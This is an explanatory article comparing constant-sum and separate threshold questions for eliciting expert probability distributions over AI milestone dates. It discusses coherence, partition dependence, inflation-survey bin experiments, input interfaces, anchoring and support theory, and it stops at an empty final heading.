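# Constant-sum and separate threshold questions for eliciting probability distributions over AI milestones

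## The two question formats and how one converts into the other

An AI milestone is a defined achievement in artificial intelligence, such as the first system that can do all of a programmer's job. Surveys often ask experts when a milestone will arrive. Nobody knows the date, so a full answer is a subjective probability distribution, which gives one person's degrees of belief in each possible date and in the milestone never arriving. Two well-informed experts can hold quite different distributions without either having miscalculated.

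Survey designers commonly elicit a probability distribution from an expert in one of two ways. In a constant-sum question, the expert divides 100% among outcomes of which exactly one will happen. In a set of threshold questions, the expert gives the chance that the milestone arrives by one date, then the chance that it arrives by a later date, and so on. The choice of format can change a survey's forecast because people, unlike a perfectly consistent forecaster, may not express the same beliefs in both formats.

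### Why a survey asks for more than one number

A forecast quoted as a single year can be misread if readers don't know whether it is a mode or a median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. For Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. His median, the date by which he put the chance at 50%, had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Several newspapers later reported that he had pushed his forecast back. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected that the reporters had compared the old mode with new figures of a different kind. The Washington Post, for instance, had compared it with Kokotajlo's new median, which was December 2030 as of January 2026. If a bare year means the middle of that year, his median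 had moved by about two and a half years, but comparing the old mode with the new median makes the shift look like three and a half.

Comparing medians with medians would have avoided that error, but a median still leaves out much of an expert's distribution. Suppose two experts both give the end of 2036 as their median. One puts 20% on arrival by the end of 2030 and 30% on arrival after 2040 or never. The other puts 2% and 10% on the same two outcomes. A regulator deciding whether a law must be ready by 2030 would get very different advice from each.

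A real forecast has the same variety in it. Metaculus (2024), an online platform that collects and scores predictions, hosts a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Forecasters estimate when an AI system working independently will settle one of them and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In one snapshot, the combined forecast of 17 people had a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030, a median date of December 2035, a 75% chance by August 2045, and 7.3% of the probability after January 2070. All four figures describe one distribution. A reader who saw only the median would not know that the group gave success before 2030 a better than one in four chance.

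### One milestone in both formats

Let the milestone be the first appearance of some carefully defined AI system. The constant-sum question offers four bins, which are the exclusive ranges into which such a question divides the possible outcomes:

- by the end of 2030
- 2031–2035
- 2036–2040
- after 2040 or never

The expert enters four percentages that total 100. The instructions can be short. In *Eliciting a Distribution*, an example on an Ohio State University economics site, respondents enter a probability for each range and read that "Your entries should sum to 100." Without the words "or never" in the last bin, an expert who doubts that the system will ever exist would have to assign the probability of that outcome to a date range.

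In the threshold version, respondents answer three separate questions, giving the probability that the system will have appeared by the end of 2030, by the end of 2035 and by the end of 2040. Each answer is a cumulative probability because it covers all dates up to the threshold. A fourth question covering every remaining possibility, including that the system never appears, would add nothing because the answer would always be 100%.

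Suppose the expert fills the four bins with 20, 25, 25 and 30%. Running totals give the threshold answers.

| Period | Probability in the bin | Cumulative probability at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 45% |
| 2036–2040 | 25% | 70% |
| After 2040 or never | 30% | (100%) |

Subtraction converts threshold answers back into bin probabilities. An expert who answers 20, 45 and 70% to the three threshold questions has put 20% on the first bin, 45 − 20 = 25% on the second, 70 − 45 = 25% on the third and 100 − 70 = 30% on the last. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the bin probabilities and *F*₁ to *F*₃ the cumulative ones. Then *F*ₖ = *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ, and *p*ₖ = *F*ₖ − *F*ₖ₋₁, where *F*₀ is 0 and *F*₄ is 100%. Both formats collect the same amount of information, since the constant-sum question's required total fixes the fourth entry once the expert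 has chosen the other three.

The same subtraction works on published thresholds. A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a rough probability. On one such market, in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the listed chances that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI) were 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Those figures imply 15% for the period before 2027, 11% for 2027, 18% for 2028–2029, and 56% for 2030 or later or never. They concern an announcement by one company, which is not the same event as the existence of the system. The "before 2030" contract has a deadline of December 31, 2029, a year earlier than "by the end of 2030", so subtracting one kind of threshold from the other gives bins of the wrong length.

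Neither format shows how probability is spread within a bin. The 25% on 2031–2035 could lie evenly across the five years or almost entirely in 2031, and the answers would be the same in both formats. To draw a smooth curve, an analyst has to assume a shape. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, to the three points from each respondent.

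### When the two are equivalent

The conversion depends on coherence, which means that the stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. Bin probabilities are coherent if none is negative and they total 100%. Threshold answers are coherent if each lies between 0 and 100% and none is lower than the answer for an earlier date. This last rule is called monotonicity, and it holds because a system that has appeared by 2035 has also appeared by 2040. Each coherent set of bin probabilities corresponds to exactly one coherent set of threshold answers, and vice versa.

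Answers outside those limits don't convert into a valid probability distribution. If an expert answers 20, 45 and 40% to the three threshold questions, subtraction gives a probability of minus 5% for 2036–2040. Equal answers are valid, so 20, 45 and 45% means that the expert sees no chance of a first appearance between 2036 and 2040. In the constant-sum format, bins of 25, 30, 30 and 25% total 110%, and no set of threshold answers corresponds to them. An analyst can adjust incoherent answers to make them consistent, but the adjusted numbers partly reflect the analyst's judgment.

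An expert might fill the bins with 20, 25, 25 and 30% and then, on another day, answer the threshold questions with 10, 30 and 50%. Each set of answers is coherent, but they describe different beliefs, since the second set converts to bins of 10, 20, 20 and 50%. Answers to the two formats should match because the formats are equivalent, but whether they do is an empirical question. One known reason to doubt it is partition dependence, the tendency of stated probabilities to change with the number and boundaries of the bins.

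It is tempting to check threshold answers by adding them up, and that check is mistaken. The answers 20, 45 and 70% total 135%, and nothing is wrong with them. The events overlap: a system that appears in 2029 meets all three deadlines. (The total does have a meaning. It says that the expert expects the system to meet 1.35 of the three deadlines on average.)

A survey could also ask separate yes/no questions about exclusive outcomes, with one question for each of the four bins, such as whether the system will first appear by the end of 2030 or whether it will first appear in 2031–2035. As with threshold questions, each question has its own answer and the survey shows no total. But exactly one of the four outcomes will happen, so the answers should total 100%, and respondents have to check this themselves.

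Metaculus has long collected forecasts in this looser way, in question groups. According to its help pages, a group consists of independent subquestions, forecasters may skip any of them, and the group medians need not total 100% even when only one outcome can occur. This can happen even if every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three people divide 100% among three exclusive outcomes as 60-30-10, 10-60-30 and 30-10-60. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the three medians total 90%. Nested thresholds avoid this problem because, if every forecaster answers all the dates and obeys monotonicity, the medians obey it too, and subtraction then yields proper bins.

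### Quantile questions

Both formats fix the dates and ask for probabilities. A quantile question instead fixes a probability and asks for the matching date, as in "By what year do you think there is a 50% chance that the system will have appeared?" *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a review of ways to elicit distributions from experts, treats questions about probabilities and questions about quantiles as two ways to obtain the same distribution.

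Converting between quantiles and the other formats takes more than addition and subtraction. The expert with cumulative probabilities of 45% at the end of 2035 and 70% at the end of 2040 must have a median between those dates. If the probability accrues evenly over the five years, the median falls at the end of 2036, but if most of it accrues later, the median could be in 2039. The 75% point falls in "after 2040 or never", so it can't be dated from these answers, and it doesn't exist if the expert thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone is never reached.

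The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, deals with "never" by splitting the question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. The median expert gave 80% to the first part; on the second, the experts' figures were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The conditional dates are easy to misquote. For a single expert with exactly those answers, the overall chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, and the overall median falls around 2057. (The published numbers are medians across many people, so the multiplication is only a rough guide to the panel as a whole.)

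Grace and colleagues asked some survey respondents threshold questions about the probability of a milestone within 10, 25 and 50 years. They asked others for the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90%. They called the two framings logically equivalent, but found that respondents did not treat them as equivalent on any of the prediction questions. They knew of no clear guidance on which framing was more accurate, and averaged the two. This is good evidence that AI researchers can answer logically equivalent formats inconsistently, but it is not evidence about constant-sum questions, which the comparison did not include.

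A finding about "probability questions" may concern either format, because researchers use the label differently. For Falconer and colleagues, a typical probability question is about the chance that a quantity is at or below a stated level, which makes it a threshold question. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* uses "probability" for a format with five exclusive bins, which it compares with quantile questions at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95%.

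### Where the formats appear

Forecasting platforms use all of these arrangements, sometimes side by side. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page gives a scoring rule for questions in which forecasters spread probability over ordered answer options, such as consecutive ranges. Manifold, a prediction-market site, lets the creator of a multiple-choice market decide whether the answers' probabilities must total 100% or are independent. Expert panels also use threshold questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For date questions on Metaculus, forecasters use sliders to shape a whole curve instead of using either format. They can combine up to four bell curves, and a reader can take bins, thresholds or quantiles from the result.

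The Metaculus multiple-choice question is the clearest case of an enforced total. Metaculus introduced the format only for topics where exactly one option will occur, and required valid forecasts to total 100%. A running total appears below the options, and an "Auto-sum" button distributes any remainder among them in proportion to their entries. In the four-bin example, entries of 20, 25, 25 and 28.5% total 98.5%, and the button would change them to roughly 20.3, 25.4, 25.4 and 28.9%. The forecaster may have meant the missing 1.5 points for the last bin, but the button would instead slightly raise the chance of arrival by the end of 2035, from 45% to about 45.7%.

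Metaculus also told its users that forecasts would be more accurate because they would be coherent, but its announcement included no measurements to support this. Coherence rules out some bad forecasts, such as probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes that add up to 130%, but it doesn't rule out confident mistakes. An expert who puts 100% on "by the end of 2030" is coherent, but if the system first appears in 2038, they will have given the actual outcome a probability of 0%.

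## How a required total of 100% shapes the answers

A required total makes an answer coherent, but the list of bins still influences how the respondent splits the 100%.

Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, used a typical constant-sum question from the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. It asks for the percent chance that inflation over the next 12 months will fall in each of ten bins, from "12% or higher" at the top of the page to deflation (falling prices) of 12% or more at the bottom. The respondent types numbers beside the bins and sees a running total change with each entry. The total must be 100, so the respondent has to place the remaining 15 points if it is at 85, or decide which bins to cut if it is at 110.

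Adjusting earlier answers to reach 100% can improve a forecast. An expert forecasting when AI will reach a milestone might put 30%, 40% and 30% on the three periods up to 2040, leaving nothing for "after 2040 or never". A zero there would rule out any delay past 2040, so the expert has a reason to take points from the earlier bins. Respondents see every possible outcome before they finish, and analysts don't have to correct the answers afterward.

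But a correct total can also hide confusion. After respondents had filled in bins that added up to 100%, Becker and colleagues asked them for a single forecast of inflation and checked whether it fitted the distribution they had just given. They calculated the lowest and highest mean each answer allowed by placing all of each bin's probability at its lower edge, then at its upper edge. With the standard bins, only 62% of respondents gave a single forecast inside that range. Some of the others may have been reporting the most likely rate instead of the mean, but the result for the median was almost the same, at 63%.

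For this reason, some researchers don't require answers to total 100%. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, asked people for the chance that an event would happen and the chance that it would not. They considered forcing the two answers to total 100% but decided against it so that they could study any departures from that total.

### Partition dependence

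Ding and Feldman were repeating experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), whose article *Partition priming in judgment under uncertainty* is an early demonstration of partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday will be the hottest or it won't) and the second suggests seven. A person with no information who treats all the possibilities as equally likely would answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second. Psychologists call this equal split an ignorance prior.

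In the original study, 94 people answered three questions of this kind. Among those who read the wording that suggests many possibilities, 49% of the answers matched an equal split across them, compared with 19% among those who read the two-way wording. The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. In another study, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and judged her chance of an offer. The median answer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the wording that suggests many possibilities.

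In their replication with 603 Americans, Ding and Feldman found weaker effects. The wording changed answers about the hottest day, a lacrosse league and the job applicant, but they found no consistent effect on a question about share prices or a choice between a sure $10 and a bet. None of these experiments used a constant-sum question. They varied the wording and left respondents to imagine the possibilities, so they are better evidence of what causes partition dependence than of how large it is in a survey with printed bins.

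In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied a common way of eliciting probabilities that is closer to the survey designer's situation. An analyst lists exclusive events that cover every possibility, and the respondent judges the probability of each. Across five studies, the answers leaned towards an equal split over whatever events the analyst listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from the equal split and then adjust too little for what they believe. They concluded that older explanations, such as that a listed event comes to mind more easily or that respondents guess what the researcher wants, could not fully account for the effect.

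Clemen and Ulu (2008) put the idea into a simple linear model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. In the terms used here, it is a weighted average:

stated probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × (share of the bins)

The weight λ runs from 0, for a respondent who ignores the bins, to 1, for a respondent who spreads the 100% equally over them. Suppose an expert with a λ of 0.2 believes there is a 40% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2035. In a survey with four bins, one of which is "by the end of 2035", that bin's equal share is 25%, and the expert states 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 37%. Another version splits that bin into three (by the end of 2029, 2030–2032 and 2033–2035) and leaves the rest unchanged. The same period now covers three of the six bins, so its equal share is 50%, and the expert's three entries add up to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2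 × 50 = 42%.

The expert's belief is the same in both versions, and both total 100% because the beliefs and the shares each total 100%. A running total therefore can't reveal this bias.

An analyst can use the model to measure λ by randomly assigning respondents to the two versions of the survey. The two groups should then hold the same beliefs on average, so any difference in their answers comes from the difference in shares. Dividing the 5-point difference in answers by the 25-point difference in shares gives a λ of 0.2. The analyst can then recover the underlying belief from the stated 37%: (37 − 0.2 × 25) / 0.8 = 40. Clemen and Ulu proposed their own correction based on the model and reported preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence.

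### Moving the bins in an inflation survey

Becker and colleagues ran the most direct test of bin boundaries. In December 2021, when US inflation was 7.2%, they gave each of 1,301 Americans one of 13 sets of bins, with about 100 people per set. The standard set ran from −12 to 12%, with an open-ended bin at each end and narrower bins near zero. For the other 12 sets, they shifted all the boundaries up or down by 4 or 12 points in four, stretched or squeezed them in four, and split or merged bins near the middle in four.

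Respondents' inflation forecasts changed with the bin boundaries. The average mean forecast was 5.56% with the standard bins, 8.15% when the researchers raised every boundary by 12 points, and −0.32% when they lowered every boundary by the same amount. The negative figure needs caution because the lowered scale put all positive inflation into one open-ended bin, "0% or higher", and the mean depends on the width that an analyst assumes for that bin. The probability of deflation requires no such assumption, and respondents still gave it 35.67% on average with the lowered bins, compared with 9.31% with the standard bins and 3.03% with the raised ones.

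Widening the bins made people look less certain. When the researchers doubled every boundary, the average standard deviation of a respondent's forecast rose from 3.08 to 6.08 points, and when they halved every boundary, it fell to 1.84. This was apparently because people used about six of the ten bins however wide the bins were, even though the same forecast fits in fewer bins when they are wider. For example, a forecast of inflation between 0 and 8% covers three standard bins, two double-width bins or one quadruple-width bin. Professional forecasters behave similarly. When the bins in the Survey of Professional Forecasters became half as wide, forecasters used only slightly more of them, and their measured uncertainty fell noticeably (Glas and Hartmann 2022, cited by Becker and colleagues).

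The pattern held in a much larger German sample. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, included two of the altered sets in its household survey in June 2022 and got 4,094 usable responses across those two sets and the standard one. Raising the boundaries by 4 points lowered the average probability of deflation from 7.10% to 3.72%. In *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the experiments with a method that separates a change in a forecast's location from a change in its spread, and also found changes that fit the predictions Becker and colleagues had registered in advance.

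Becker and colleagues report average probabilities instead of values of λ. Under the linear model, the implied λ for each altered set in the table is the change in average probability divided by the change in the share of the bins.

| Change to the standard US bins | Inflation range | Share of the bins | Average probability | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries × 0.25 | −2 to 2% | 2 of 10 → 6 of 10 | 13.0 → 26.0% | 0.33 |
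| Boundaries × 0.5 | −4 to 4% | 4 of 10 → 6 of 10 | 34.5 → 36.1% | 0.08 |
| Boundaries × 2 | −8 to 8% | 6 of 10 → 4 of 10 | 68.5 → 61.2% | 0.36 |
| Boundaries × 4 | −8 to 8% | 6 of 10 → 2 of 10 | 68.5 → 52.7% | 0.39 |
| Central bins split (12 bins) | −2 to 2% | 2 of 10 → 4 of 12 | 13.0 → 17.3% | 0.32 |
| Central bins merged (8 bins) | −4 to 4% | 4 of 10 → 2 of 8 | 34.5 → 26.6% | 0.53 |
| Central bins merged (6 bins) | −8 to 8% | 6 of 10 → 2 of 6 | 68.5 → 58.9% | 0.36 |

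Six of the seven values lie between 0.32 and 0.53. They are rough because every row uses the same comparison group of 101 people, and the two smallest changes in probability were not statistically significant at the 5% level. With a λ of 0.36, the middle value, the two versions of the milestone question above would differ by 9 points instead of 5.

But a single λ doesn't fit all the data. Half of the standard bins covered deflation, so with a λ of 0.36, even a respondent certain that prices would rise should have put 18% there. Respondents put an average of 9.3% there. One explanation is that people leave the bins they consider implausible at or near zero and spread their probability too evenly over the others.

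Bins of unequal width can also add a peak to the plotted distribution that the respondent may never have intended. One respondent in the US survey put 10% on inflation of 2–4%, 15% on 4–8%, 45% on 8–12% and 30% on anything higher. Those numbers rise to a single peak at 8–12%. But the density is 5% per point of inflation in the 2–4% bin and 3.75% in the 4–8% bin, so the plotted curve has a second peak at 2–4%. The same thing happened with 112 of the 1,279 usable US responses. A survey on AI that mixes five-year and ten-year bins could produce similar false peaks.

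### Whether the bins are useful information

Becker and colleagues also argue that partition dependence need not be irrational, because people may reasonably assume that a central bank centres its bins on inflation rates it considers plausible. A household with only a vague idea of future inflation can learn something from that and use it in its answer.

In support, they point out that lowering the bins by 12 points moved the mean forecast by 5.88 points, while raising them by 12 moved it by 2.59. A simple pull towards the middle of the page should have the same effect in both directions. This evidence is weak because the larger figure again depends on the assumed width of that open-ended bin. With shifts of 4 points, the difference between the two directions was not significant.

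The answers to later questions count against the defence that respondents learned something about inflation from the bins. After filling in the bins, respondents said whether they expected inflation or deflation and then gave a single forecast. If they had learned from the bins, these answers should have shifted too. But for each of the four shifted sets, neither answer differed significantly, at the 5% level, from the answers of people who saw the standard bins. A small effect could go undetected in groups of 100, but the bins had changed the probabilities by a lot.

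Even if the defence is right, it doesn't help a survey meant to measure what experts think. An expert who pulls a forecast forward because the last dated bin ends in 2040 is partly repeating the survey designer's guess. Becker and colleagues suggest centring the bins on each respondent's own single forecast. A later paper by Becker, Duersch and colleagues, *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, found that bins centred on zero had distorted households' answers during the high inflation of 2022 and 2023. It also reports two randomised experiments on moving the bins towards what households expected.

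### Whether expertise helps

Knowledge of the subject seems to reduce partition dependence without removing it. Fox and Clemen found a smaller bias among people who knew more about the topic, but they also found the bias among top experts in decision analysis. Decision analysts elicit probabilities as part of their work, so training in probability evidently doesn't eliminate the bias. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, 2005) also found a weaker effect among people with more relevant experience in a related experiment on dividing money and choices instead of probability.

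The inflation experiments were less encouraging. Becker and colleagues compared respondents by education, financial literacy and whether they knew the Federal Reserve's inflation target, and found little evidence that better-informed respondents were less sensitive to the bins. These are modest measures of knowledge, and few of the respondents were probably forecasters. AI researchers know far more about their field than households know about inflation, but they may not know much about when a milestone will arrive, which is the knowledge that would have to make them less sensitive to the bins.

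Asking for a probability range doesn't avoid partition dependence either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports it among untrained people who gave a lower and an upper probability for each event.

### Two ways of filling the same bins

Even with identical bins, page layout affects the answer. In *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, Hu and Simmons (2024) compared the Distribution Builder with an interface that had a slider for each bin, in ten preregistered studies with a total of 14,553 participants. In the version of the Distribution Builder illustrated in Decision Science News' *Build your own distribution builders*, people drop balls into buckets and watch a histogram grow. Both interfaces ask constant-sum questions, as the description in Hu and Simmons's *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?* (2020) shows.

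In most of the studies there was a correct distribution to compare with the answers. The supplement to the article expresses the error as a percentage of the error that a person would make by putting the same amount in every bin. These are the results of the first study, which had 1,276 participants:

| Correct distribution | Distribution Builder | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 60.3% | 66.8% |
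| Long tail towards low values | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Long tail towards high values | 82.5% | 76.0% |

The Distribution Builder did better except when the correct distribution had a long tail towards high values. Results for that shape were mixed across the ten studies. The difference between the interfaces was small compared with the error that remained. When the correct distribution had a long tail in either direction, people's error with either interface was at least three quarters as large as if they had ignored the question and filled every bin equally.

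Hu and Simmons traced the difference to where people begin. In their fourth study, 73 to 81% of slider users, depending on the condition, started with one of the first two bins, compared with 63 to 67% of Distribution Builder users. People who start at the low end tend to put too much probability there. The tenth study tested this by reversing the order of the sliders, and the excess followed the bins' position on the screen. Hu and Simmons measured the largest gap between each participant's cumulative probabilities and the correct ones. When the correct distribution had a long tail towards low values, this gap averaged 22 points with the usual order and 18 with the reversed order. When the tail ran towards high values, it averaged 20 points with the usual order and 23 with the reversed order.

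An AI survey that lists the earliest dates first and uses sliders might get forecasts that are slightly too early. This is an extrapolation, and forecasts for AI milestones often have a long tail towards late dates. Hu and Simmons found that no method was consistently better for distributions of that shape.

A third interface may work better than both kinds of entry that surveys commonly use. Crosetto and De Haan, in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, tested a tool called Click-and-Drag against typed numbers, sliders and a curve-shaping tool like the one on Metaculus, and found it the fastest and most accurate. According to *The performance comparison paper*, a page about the experiment, 372 online workers had 45 or 15 seconds to copy a distribution shown on the screen, using 7, 15 or 30 bins. The experiment therefore tested how easily people can enter a distribution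 they already have, but not how well they form one.

### Rounding and automatic rescaling

People tend to give round numbers, which may not add up to the required 100%. Suppose an expert's beliefs for the four original bins are 22, 27, 24 and 27%. Rounded to the nearest 5, they become 20, 25, 25 and 25, which total 95, so the expert has to put the missing 5 points somewhere. Adding them to the first bin raises the forecast chance of arrival by the end of 2030 by a quarter, from 20% to 25%, while adding them to the last bin leaves it at 20%. The choice may depend only on which bin the expert looked at last. With more bins, respondents have more entries to round, and someone who thinks in steps of 5 can only enter a belief of 2% as 0 or 5.

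Automatic rescaling, like that of the "Auto-sum" button on Metaculus, does little harm when the entries add up to 98 or 101. It is much worse when the respondent has misunderstood the question. Suppose an expert reads the four bins as deadlines and enters cumulative probabilities of 20, 45, 70 and 100%. The entries total 235, and rescaling turns them into about 8.5, 19.1, 29.8 and 42.6%. The result looks like an ordinary forecast, but it gives an 8.5% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, when the expert meant 20%, and a 57% chance by the end of 2040, when the expert meant 70%.

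Becker and colleagues excluded respondents whose totals were wrong instead of rescaling their answers. Their survey asked people once to correct a wrong total and then let them submit it anyway, which 20 of the 1,301 US respondents did. Excluding people loses data, but if a survey stores the original entries, analysts can sometimes do better than either method. An analyst who sees 20, 45, 70 and 100 can guess that the expert entered cumulative probabilities, check with the expert, and recover the intended probability for each bin by subtraction.

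## How separate threshold questions shape the answers

Answers to separate threshold questions do not have to add up to a fixed total. An expert who answers 45% for the end of 2035 and 70% for the end of 2040 has put 25% on the years in between, but the questionnaire does not show that figure, so the expert can finish the whole set without considering it.

Asking about each threshold separately makes each answer easier to give, because the expert weighs one event against its opposite and doesn't have to allocate leftover probability. It also removes one source of partition dependence, since there are no bins to divide the 100% among, although the survey designer still chooses the dates.

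Separate threshold questions also make it easy for sceptics to express their doubts, which quantile questions don't always allow. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked AI researchers and the US public when an AI system would first be able to perceive and feel. Some respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90%. They couldn't answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warned that this may have made the forecasts too early. Others gave the chance that such a system existed already, would exist by 2034 and would exist by 2100, so anyone who thought it impossible could enter 0% for all three.

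Separate answers also leave more evidence of confusion than answers that must add up to a fixed total. An analyst who sees threshold answers of 20%, 45% and 40% knows that something went wrong, because the answers rise and then fall.

### Falling, bunched and anchored answers

Answers violate monotonicity when the probability falls as the date moves later. Some violations are slips or come from a change of mind between screens. An expert might think about recent progress when answering the 2035 question and about obstacles when answering the 2040 question.

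Other errors come from reading "by the end of 2040" as "between 2036 and 2040". Suppose an expert would assign 30, 25, 15 and 30% to the four bins, and enters the first three numbers as threshold answers. The correct answers would be 30, 55 and 70%. The analyst can spot this mistake because cumulative probabilities cannot fall. But if the expert's bins are 20, 25, 25 and 30%, the same misreading produces 20, 25 and 25%, which is coherent. The analyst would then record a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2040 for someone who meant 70%. Wording such as "at any time before the end of 2040" should prevent some of these errors.

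Bunched answers are harder to judge. An expert who gives 30%, 32% and 33% for 2030, 2035 and 2040 has not contradicted themselves. Perhaps they think current methods will either succeed within a few years or never succeed. Or perhaps they settled on "about 30%" for the milestone in general and paid little attention to the date, much as people can neglect the size of a catastrophe when they judge its probability. Subtracting each answer from the next shows that they have put 30% on the period to 2030, 2% on the next five years and 1% on the five after that. An expert who sees those figures can quickly say whether they match what they believe.

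Seeing several dates together also prompts people to give a different answer for each. Asking each respondent about a single randomly chosen date is therefore a tougher test of whether they take the date into account, but then no respondent gives a whole distribution.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already in mind, can also flatten the answers. Suppose an expert would give 20% for 2030, 45% for 2035 and 70% for 2040 after careful thought. Starting with 2030, they enter 20% and then move up too little, to 38% and 55%. Starting with 2040, they enter 70% and then move down too little, to 52% for 2035 and 35% for 2030. Both sets of answers are coherent, so a coherence check cannot detect the anchoring. But they differ by 15 points for both 2030 and 2040, and a survey can detect such differences by randomising the order of the dates and comparing the groups.

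### Support theory and subadditivity

When separate questions cover mutually exclusive outcomes, the probabilities people give often add up to more than 100%. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that this happens because people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description that spells out the possibilities usually gets a higher probability than one that leaves them implicit.

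In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes. Those three categories cover every natural cause, but their estimates total 73%. This pattern, in which the separately judged parts of an event add up to more than the whole, is called subadditivity.

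The theory has a simple formula. Let *s*(A) be the support for a description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and let B be the alternative. Then

judged probability of A = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

When an outcome has several mutually exclusive alternatives, people judging its probability lump them together as "anything else", according to Brenner and Koehler's *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*. The alternatives then seem less likely than they would if considered one by one, so people assign too much probability to the outcome in the question.

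Suppose the four bins for an AI milestone have support of 20, 25, 25 and 30, and that the other bins keep only 60% of their support when lumped together as the alternative to the one in question. An expert asked only about 2031–2035 would answer 25 / (25 + 0.6 × 75), or about 36%. The answers to separate questions about all four bins would be 29, 36, 36 and 42%, which add up to 143%.

With two outcomes, the answers don't exceed 100% in total, because the expert compares the same two descriptions whether the question is about arrival by the end of 2030 or no arrival by then. In the example, the answers would be about 29% and 71%. Both would still be biased, since the first is nine points higher than the 20% the expert would give if lumping had no effect, and the second is lower by the same amount.

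A medical experiment tested these predictions on periods of time, which makes it unusually relevant to milestone dates. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of just one of four outcomes. These were the average answers:

| Outcome | Average probability |
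|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total ran from 134 to 194%. With only about 13 physicians per outcome, the individual averages are imprecise, but even the lower end of that interval is far above 100%. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to treat the choice of question as a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues also gave the case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, almost exactly the 100% that the theory predicts for two outcomes.

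The physicians' result applies directly to a survey that asks separately whether a milestone will first arrive in 2031–2035, in 2036–2040, and so on. It applies only indirectly to nested thresholds, because each threshold question has two outcomes and there is no fixed total that the answers in a set could exceed.

With threshold questions, two ways of reaching the same probability are likely to give different answers. The physicians who put 69% on surviving more than ten years would presumably have put about 31% on death within ten years, since people's probabilities for two complementary outcomes tend to total 100%. Adding their colleagues' answers for the three shorter periods gives 95%. Threshold questions about death in hospital and death within ten years might therefore have produced answers of 14% and 31%, leaving only 17% for the time between. Physicians asked directly about the two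 periods in that time gave 26% and 55%, a total of 81%. The probabilities in the medical literature were lower than the physicians' for all four outcomes, so the actual chance of death within ten years was between 31% and 95%.

Requiring a fixed total doesn't stop the answers from depending on which possibilities are listed. In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues told 59 hospital doctors that their probabilities for a patient's diagnosis should add to 100%. Doctors given a short list of diagnoses assigned 50% to "none of the above". Others saw a longer list that named some of the diagnoses this option had covered, and they assigned 69% to those diagnoses and "none of the above" combined. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

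A more detailed description does not always raise a probability. In later experiments by other researchers, naming typical examples of a category did not change the probability people gave it, and naming atypical examples lowered it. Subadditivity is common, but its size depends on the question.

When forecasters can see all the options, their probabilities may total much closer to 100%. On Metaculus, separate questions about 20 possible winners of the 2024 US presidential election once had probabilities totalling more than 104%. Somebody outside the list could also have won, so a coherent total would have been at most 100%. Subadditivity is one possible cause, but two more mundane ones would be enough to explain the excess. Medians of many people's forecasts need not total 100%, and tiny overestimates add up over a long list. For example, an extra half a percentage point on each of ten candidates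 with almost no chance adds five points.

*Support Theory* reports a larger excess (more subadditivity) when the evidence is compatible with several of the outcomes. Striking progress in AI could have this effect on a milestone survey, since it can make the milestone arriving in each of the next few periods sound more plausible when an expert considers that period alone.

### Repairing answers that fall

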